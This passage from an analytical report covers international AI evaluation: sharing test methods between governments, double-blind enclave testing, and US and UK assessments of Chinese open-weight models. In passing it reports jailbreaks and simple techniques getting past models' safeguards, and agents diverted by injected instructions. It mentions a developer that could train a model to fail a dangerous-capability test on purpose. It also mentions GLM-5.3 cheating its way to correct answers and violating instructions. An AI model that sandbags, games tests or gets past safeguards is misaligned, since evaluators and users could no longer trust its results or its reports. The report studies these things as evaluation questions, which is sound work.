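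Pooling two institutes' results makes sense only if their test set-ups match. If the first institute allowed one million tokens and the second allowed ten million, a pooled success rate of 45% would describe neither test. With a shared protocol, each could rerun the task with the other's budget. If the higher rate follows the larger budget, the budget explains the gap. If the second institute still gets the higher rate with the smaller budget, the testers should look for a difference that neither recorded, such as a broken file or a different way of extracting answers.

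A government that cannot get the model contributes no runs. If both institutes have the model but confidentiality terms stop them from comparing transcripts, they know only that one saw three successes and the other six, and officials may quote whichever figure suits them. The loss is worse when a single institute does all the testing, because it has no second score that might make it doubt its own. Singapore's team, working alone, would have had little reason to question 89.9%.

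### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start.
- They should publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the effort they put into elicitation to the purpose, since a model's best performance and its everyday performance are different things.
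- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
- They should consider other languages and cultures.

The exercises show how easily good testers miss these points, even though most of them sound obvious. The rule about elicitation applies directly to the SQuAD scores. The American team's 82.7 is closer to the model's best performance, while the British team's 73.3 may be closer to what a casual user would get. Which score is right depends on which of the two the testers want to measure.

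The members left five questions open: whether an evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm); what to prioritise when money and staff are short; what to publish; how flexible report templates should be; and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice document. This guide for third-party evaluators covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation, keeping logs and finding faults. Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on testing whole systems, what to publish, and priorities. UK AISI lists no paper on report templates or risk models.

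The guidance should make it easier to see why two scores differ, if evaluators follow it and publish their settings. They would still need to exchange code and logs, which is how the pilot teams found their fault.

### Two readings of the new name

Critics could see the new name as a retreat from safety. In 2024 the founding members said they wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm, and NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* announced a joint statement on risk assessment alongside the launch. The British announcement of December 2025 discusses public trust and the adoption of AI, but it mentions safety only as part of the Network's old name and does not mention risk. The strongest evidence for this reading, though, is that a network founded to understand risks now treats it as an open question whether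 an evaluation has to start from a risk model.

The other reading is that the members narrowed the agenda to something the United States could still support. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) raised doubts about American commitment within days of the Network's launch. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and the American institute, CAISI, took no part in the agents exercise. An international network of "safety institutes" would have been an awkward place for CAISI, whereas its parent agency, NIST, has always worked on measurement. The United States was still listed as a member in July 2026, and the Network designed its guidance to complement a NIST document, AI 800-2.

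No government has said publicly that it wanted the new name for this reason. Officially, the name reflects the Network's "evolving priorities". The United States had also not left the Network, so it may not have needed persuading to stay.

The second reading fits the record better, partly because the Network's work was about measurement from the beginning. Its first exercise used school maths problems, and the reports on the next two also emphasized method over results. But those later exercises tested whether models would help with crimes and fraud, and the Network has run no comparable test since it was renamed. If it never runs another, the critics will have a stronger case.

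The United States' continued membership in the Network has so far helped the other members more with methods than with testing. CAISI did not join the agents exercise, but the participants ran Cybench with software that CAISI had published for anyone to use.

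## Sharing methods and findings between governments

Teams in the Network's exercises could share nearly everything with each other. Most of the models were open, and the tasks in the agents exercise came from public benchmarks, according to the AI Security Institute. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities produces the same kinds of information, but some of it could cause harm if it leaked.

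### Six kinds of information

| Information | What a partner gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| General method | Fewer beginner's mistakes and more comparable results | Very little, if the account stays general |
| Software | A working test set-up from the first day | Little if the code is already open |
| Test questions | The ability to repeat the test exactly | Hazardous knowledge; questions that developers could train on |
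| Raw results | A chance to find errors | Dangerous answers, and the prompts that produced them |
| Discovered weaknesses | A warning, and an attack to try on other models | A working attack, until the developer repairs the flaw |
| Details of safeguards | A better idea of where to attack | Trade secrets, and a guide to getting past the safeguards |

An institute usually owns its methods, software and test questions, and can decide whether to share them. But results, weaknesses and details of safeguards come from a developer's model, so the developer may have a say in whether the institute shares them. The British and American institutes accepted this limit on sharing in their 2024 memorandum.

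Raw results are sensitive because they include transcripts as well as scores. The transcripts show which prompts worked and, in a capability test, what the model said in reply. They are also what a partner needs most. The pilot teams could not have explained Singapore's low maths score without them.

A warning about a weakness is most useful to a partner government before the developer has fixed it, which is also when a leak would be most dangerous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. It also calls for a precise scope, tiers of access, and enforceable handling rules.

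### Inspect and Moonshot

Testing software already moves easily between countries. AISI's Inspect is an open-source framework that sends tasks to a model, records the answers and grades them. Singapore's Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, does a similar job. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes it as a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The Network used both tools in its 2024 pilot.

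Both programs include many public benchmarks, so a new institute can start testing without writing its own. It can also load secret questions into Inspect without sharing them, which is probably one reason governments have found software easy to share. Using the same program also removes one reason two institutes might get different scores.

The Network's guidance is just as open but limited in scope. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July, covers existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out safeguard testing, agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the design of new tests. The stated reason is that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. Because of these omissions, the guide offers little help with the work that governments most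 want to keep secret.

Governments can share some knowledge by exchanging staff. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* sets out plans for exchanges and secondments between the two countries, along with AISI's agreement to share its priority access to a British computing resource for joint research. A Canadian engineer on secondment could learn things that guides don't cover, such as which odd results are worth investigating.

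### What Britain and America should share with the Network

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sees three benefits in the two institutes sharing information with others. Agreement on standards would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would build trust in the two countries, which have better access to information and may therefore seem to bear more responsibility. Institutes with early access to each other's work could also avoid repeating it.

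Thurnherr weighs these benefits against two main risks. Developers who fear their secrets will leak may stop cooperating with an institute that cannot compel them. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help a rival state catch up or a criminal misuse a model. She also mentions a research "monoculture", in which institutes rely on the same methods and so share the same mistakes, but leaves it out of her framework.

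The framework asks two questions about any useful piece of information. Does it include sensitive proprietary material? Could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? Two clear noes mean that the institutes should share it, a yes to either means that they should withhold it from the Network for now, and anything less certain calls for a decision case by case. Thurnherr's provisional sorting is as follows:

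- **Share by default:** lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and evaluation software such as Inspect.
- **Decide case by case:** preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, and test results passed on after a model's release.
- **Withhold from the Network:** test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers, and proprietary information such as model weights.

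Information in the last group might still go to a trusted ally bilaterally.

This proposal would make pre-deployment results easier to share from the day the model launches. That protects the developer, but the other eight members get the warning only once the public is exposed to the model. Thurnherr thinks that sharing earlier could damage relations with developers and help competitors, and she is probably right about the developers. But the delay is a considerable disadvantage for a country with no early access of its own.

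Thurnherr treats the American and British institutes as a pair, describing both as being in jurisdictions with frontier developers, which gives them more direct access to information. This was always truer of the American institute, and the pairing became harder to defend when the White House's request for a US-first review in September 2026 left Britain waiting for information like any other ally. Thurnherr had also expected that if an institute lost access, it would be because it had mishandled a company's secrets. There is no sign that AISI had done so, and the request came from a government.

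The two institutes' interests have also diverged. Thurnherr counts evaluation standards among the safest things to share, but NIST now lists ensuring American "dominance" of international standards among CAISI's tasks. CAISI may still share its standards, but partly so that others adopt them.

Despite this, the framework still works if each institute applies it separately. Thurnherr warned that the two institutes might lose their advantage and that members might leave the Network, and she expected frequent revisions. The reported reversal in October also suggests that the British and American institutes remain closer than most. But the advice to share bilaterally with a trusted ally is less useful when one of the allies can change its position within a month.

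### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers the harder case of states that do not trust each other, chiefly the United States and China. Officials from the two countries discussed testing in November 2026.

Rival governments have shared safety methods before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Researchers cooperate more readily than governments do. On AI safety papers published since 2017, American researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country.

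Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation in four areas of work by four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

**Verification** means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It is one of the two easier areas because the parties can limit the check to a claim already made. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out which datasets it used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited surveillance flights to certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification still has risks, since an inspector in a data centre may notice how its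 security works.

**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices. They are relatively easy to share because they mostly codify what all the parties already know and give nobody access to a model. However, states and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own products.

**Infrastructure** is harder to share because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Infrastructure here covers much more than the evaluation software that Thurnherr would share by default, so the two positions do not necessarily conflict. Bucknall and colleagues name Inspect and Moonshot as infrastructure that probably exposes no sensitive information.

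Evaluation methods are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous capability contains some of the knowledge needed to produce it. Part of that knowledge is elicitation, or how to get a model to perform at its best. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A rival who learns a better technique from a test can use it immediately, and so can a criminal with access to an existing model. A rival developing a dangerous capability also needs to know whether the latest version of its model is better than the last, and a foreign government's test would measure this. In cyber and weapons tests, the questions themselves may reveal what the experts who wrote them know.

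These judgments rest on argument and historical examples, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid the two harder areas. Rivals could still compare tests for false or biased content, for instance. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperating in each area for later research. This gap is important, since protocols may be safe to share partly because they reveal so little. Rivals could agree on a testing procedure without learning whether each other's newest models are dangerous.

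### One case: a test of dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose AISI has a private set of 200 questions about biological work that could contribute to a weapon, with reference answers written by specialists. It could share the method, the scores or the whole set.

If AISI shares only the method, the partner learns how AISI chose and checked the questions, who graded the answers, and how well graders agreed. AISI could add some harmless examples. Thurnherr's framework would allow this by default. Bucknall and colleagues' framework would count it as a protocol, which AISI could share even with a rival if it stayed general. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, includes published design principles of this sort, including that a benchmark should measure abilities that could cause serious harm while revealing as little hazardous information as possible, and that its tasks should match the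 steps on a path to harm. Anyone may read that last principle, but not a list of the actual steps. The partner would still need specialists to write its own questions, and its scores would not be directly comparable with AISI's.

If AISI shares only the scores, the partner gets a warning it cannot assess. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a frontier model that scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, against 22.1% for experts. The review also warns that models can solve some biological benchmarks using simple features such as genetic sequence length. A partner with only the score could not tell whether this test had that flaw. Thurnherr would withhold the scores from the Network before the model's release and decide case by case afterwards. Bucknall and colleagues do not treat scores separately from tests, but by their criteria a score alone carries less risk than the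 questions because it reveals no technique. A rival or a criminal could still use it to identify which model is worth stealing.

If AISI shares the whole set, the partner can repeat the test and find bad questions, but it also gets the specialists' answers. Thurnherr says that sharing detailed evaluation methods should generally be decided case by case. This set plainly raises the security concern she asks about, so AISI should keep it from the Network and share it with a close ally at most. Full disclosure to a rival would carry at least two of the four risks, because it would help the rival build the capability and expose sensitive knowledge about weapons.

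AISI could also split the set by how sensitive the questions are. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own testing, sorts biology tests into public tests, private tests of abilities with both good and bad uses, and private tests of work directly related to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. AISI might give a close ally the full questions from the first private group, but only the method for the second.

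### Can anyone trust a secret result?

When governments withhold test questions and transcripts, nobody else can check the results, so a mistake or a convenient conclusion could go unchallenged. The Commerce Department's unpublished assessment of Fable 5 showed how much can depend on such a result. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on companies' own claims.

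Even a published result can be hard to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or detailed technical answers, and these would suggest quite different levels of danger.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that publication would ruin many of these tests. Once questions are public, developers may train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leakage in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could also train a model to fail a dangerous-capability test. Publishing the questions would make the results of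 such a test less trustworthy.

Evaluators can also let others check a result without making everything public. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED) in July 2026, argues for openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Trusted governments can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a flaw to fix it. Evaluators should describe how they made and validated a hazardous dataset instead of releasing its contents. Readers would also have learned much more about the 33-question test from a single sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary.

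The Canadian institute is more willing than Thurnherr to trust the Network. It lists the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive methods for getting past safeguards, whereas she thought the Network "in its current state" was a poor place for detailed reports of security incidents at developers. These are different kinds of secrets, but both could help an attacker.

The reply is convincing for hazardous questions and working attacks, but it does not justify hiding the number of questions, the effort put into elicitation or the margin of error, because these details would rarely help an attacker. It also assumes that at least one competent outsider sees the material kept secret. If each government trusts only its own institute, no outsider can check that material, and the objection still applies.

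### Testing without showing the test

Technology may let a tester keep its questions private while the developer keeps the model's weights private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that, until recently, either the tester had to show the developer its questions or the developer had to hand over the weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that required neither. Singapore's institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a research institute, ran a second test with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons.

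Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. The developer sends in its weights and the tester sends in its questions only after each has checked that the fingerprint matches the software it approved. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the testers did not see the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the process.

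AISI and Anthropic had tried an earlier version in 2024 with only public material: an old model, GPT-2, and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot put real secrets at risk, so it is much better evidence that organisations will accept the arrangement.

It still required a lot of trust in Google. In principle, users of an enclave rely on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this last point as a weakness. They also report that the testers could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a Chinese institute testing an American model presumably would not, especially since the chips would also come from American companies.

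The method could solve part of the biology problem for allies. AISI could run its 200 questions on a partner's model without showing them to anyone, and the partner could have good evidence of which model and which test produced the score. The partner would still have to take AISI's word that the questions were good, unless someone it trusted had read them.

The American government is also interested in evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work on them with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). National security is one possible reason for the confidentiality, but the examples in the announcement are less sensitive, such as measuring how AI affects productivity.

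Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at less than 5%, but their pilot did not try linking many machines, which the largest models would require. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles. The developer also has to agree to load the model, and whichever party launches the enclave can switch it off.

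## Testing a rival country's models without its cooperation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model without asking permission. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers they controlled. They sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so the company could not refuse them access, see their questions or change the model during testing.

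This mostly helps the American side. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed.

### What the download does not provide

The tester usually gets the model too late to prevent anything. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 36 days after release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation on the Chinese site Huxiu. Even in that time, thousands of people could have obtained copies of the model.

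Some Chinese developers now leave a gap between launching a model as an online service and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. A foreign institute could use the gap to warn the developer, though there is no public sign that AISI or CAISI sent Moonshot anything.

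The tester also has to work out for itself what a cooperative developer would explain. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and picked a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. Such details affect the results, as scores on the maths tests were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai.

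A tester cannot easily tell from a model's weights whether the developer trained it on a public test problem, so testers usually use private questions.

Finally, the tester cannot get a fault fixed in copies that people already have. Z.ai can only make its next model safer. It says that it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the download, and anyone who has the weights can undo it. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

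### CAISI's evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, as the administration's AI Action Plan had directed. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

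| Published | Chinese model | American comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on nearly every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind on hacking and software |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
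| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking |
| July 2026, with AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the leaders |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Three of these assessments came out after the reported halt to CAISI's publications in June 2026, so the halt either was short or did not apply to assessments of Chinese models.

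The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability. CAISI estimates the abilities from all the results together and puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. V4 Pro scored similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

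The overall lag obscures large differences between tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, against 72% for Opus 4.6, but it scored only 46% against 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and different weights would produce a different lag.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI attributes most of its disagreement with the company to the choice of tests, and says it committed to its list before seeing any results. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Some independent evidence supports CAISI. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index to give 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index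 v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also gives more weight to work by agents, so the private questions may not explain the whole change.

The joint test of Kimi K3 was narrower. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On UK AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which gives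 a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for its true success rate.

### Objections to the design

CAISI's main comparisons don't separate a model's nationality from whether its weights are open, because the Chinese models are open and most of the American ones are closed. The picture changes when Kimi K2 Thinking is compared with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In CAISI's own scores, Kimi K2 Thinking did better on seven of the eight benchmarks and lost only on Cybench's hacking challenges. The comparison with closed models is useful to a government worried about who has the most powerful AI, and the comparison with open ones is useful to a company choosing a model to run on its own servers.

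Safeguards are also hard to compare. CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any added filters, since that is how someone would run a downloaded copy. This gives a reasonable picture of what a criminal would face, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 behaves on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

The 2025 report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. In the later test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Censorship is a fair thing to measure, but CAISI describes no matching test for the American government's official positions. A Chinese institute could write one and report the opposite ranking.

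Another objection is that equal token limits can misrepresent what an attacker could do. Each attempt at the network attack was limited to 100 million tokens. If Kimi K3 needs more tokens than its competitors, as some users complain, that limit will make it look weaker than it would be for an attacker willing to use more. Prices also differ widely. AISI estimates that one attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed sum could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times as often. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, which V4 Pro was far from doing.

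### AISI's study of open-weight models

In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI picked as the most likely leaders among open models when they came out.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, at all levels of difficulty. V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than another model seven months older. AISI estimates from these results that the gap is four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released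 between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. It also says its set-up probably slightly understates what the open models can do, since its staff did not try to get the best performance from them. AISI does not predict that open models will keep up, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April that no open model had yet matched.

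AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from these results. CAISI's results for the same two models suggest that the warning is justified. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking but about six months behind overall. AISI placed V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI placed it eight months behind in a wider comparison. Neither institute measured whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

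### Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

A Chinese institute can download gpt-oss as easily as CAISI can download GLM-5.2. To test the strongest American models, it needs an account, and American companies limit access for users in China. These limits are unlikely to loosen. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy the abilities of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

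Those defences will probably hinder safety testing too, because distillers and testers both send a model thousands of prompts and keep the answers. Even with an account, a Chinese tester would get only the public version of the model, whereas CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had the companies' filters switched off.

Chinese state bodies test Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and began a new round in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI had earlier compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's the best for regular updates. CAICT works with an industry alliance so that Chinese companies take part. In this respect,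 its work resembles CAISI's agreements with American developers more than CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

Chinese claims about American models can rest on figures the American companies published. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a small group of partners, so Z.ai presumably used Anthropic's own score. A 0.7-point difference between two companies' set-ups is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better, since faulty settings alone lowered the Singapore team's result by six points in the Network's pilot.

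Z.ai's ExploitBench result is easier to check. The company reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than twice its predecessor's. That increase is consistent with the two scores CAISI published for the predecessor, 21.4% and 24%. CAISI had also measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%, so if the set-ups were similar, GLM-5.3 scored close to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release four months earlier.

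Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms. The researchers and firms used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Unlike CAISI, they had the developer's cooperation.

Chinese and American sources also measure the gap in different units. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. That figure and the eight-month estimate can both be true, because the gap in scores varies by test. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one maths test, where both models were close to full marks, and 34 points behind on PortBench.

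### Can a competitor's test be trusted?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CNAS (2026) has since cited CAISI's findings on weak safeguards in its case against Chinese models.

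Political pressure could push the measured gap between American and Chinese models in either direction. Lutnick wanted a large gap, which flatters American companies. People who want tighter export controls have reason to prefer a small one, which makes China look more threatening. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks this anxiety has little to do with the measurements. If she is right, accurate results will not ease it, though there may also be less to gain from falsifying them.

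CAISI has also published findings that do not fit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, although it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits step by step.

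A tester's occasional candour is not enough reason for outsiders to trust its results. They can also ask whether it published its methods, whether it ran the same tests on its own country's models, and whether anyone in a third country got the same result.

| Study | Published methods | Same tests on domestic models | Repeated in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes, with some private tests | Yes | No known repeat |
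| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes, mostly in the earlier report | Yes | No known repeat |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, with two non-public tests | Yes | Partly: AISI, on hacking only |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Yes, with some private tests | Yes | Partly: AISI agreed on short hacking tasks |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Yes, for a small set of tests | Yes, for the United States | Two countries ran it together |
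| UK AISI on open models | Budgets and task types | No British models; American ones instead | Partly: CAISI agreed on GLM-5.2 |
| CAICT, 2026 round | Few details at launch | Yes | No known repeat |
| Z.ai on GLM-5.3 | Named benchmarks | Yes, its own models | CAISI and others tested it separately |

The hacking result for GLM-5.2 has the best support. CAISI and AISI each compared the model with Opus 4.6, using largely different tasks. The two institutes are close partners, so a Chinese reader might not accept AISI's result as coming from a neutral third country. But AISI had no obvious reason to favour American companies over Chinese ones, and its finding that the gap was narrowing was not especially favourable to the American companies.

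Private testers have also evaluated GLM-5.3, but their findings agree less. Barry's study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so their commercial interest is at least as direct as CAISI's political one, though anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try the same techniques on it. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks successfully but also violated instructions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Such cheating can inflate a score if testers don't catch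 it.

An Israeli firm, A Security, got a very different result in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw. The firm did not test any of Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in web applications is a different task from taking over a corporate network. The result is a good reason to name the task when calling Chinese models "eight months behind", though it does not refute the government studies.

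DeepSeek's weights are open, so an institute in Singapore, Kenya or Beijing can download the version CAISI tested and rerun CAISI's public benchmarks. Nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions secret. Private tests provide the best evidence against DeepSeek's own claims, but readers in China have to trust CAISI's account of the results.

### Why the American review covers only closed models

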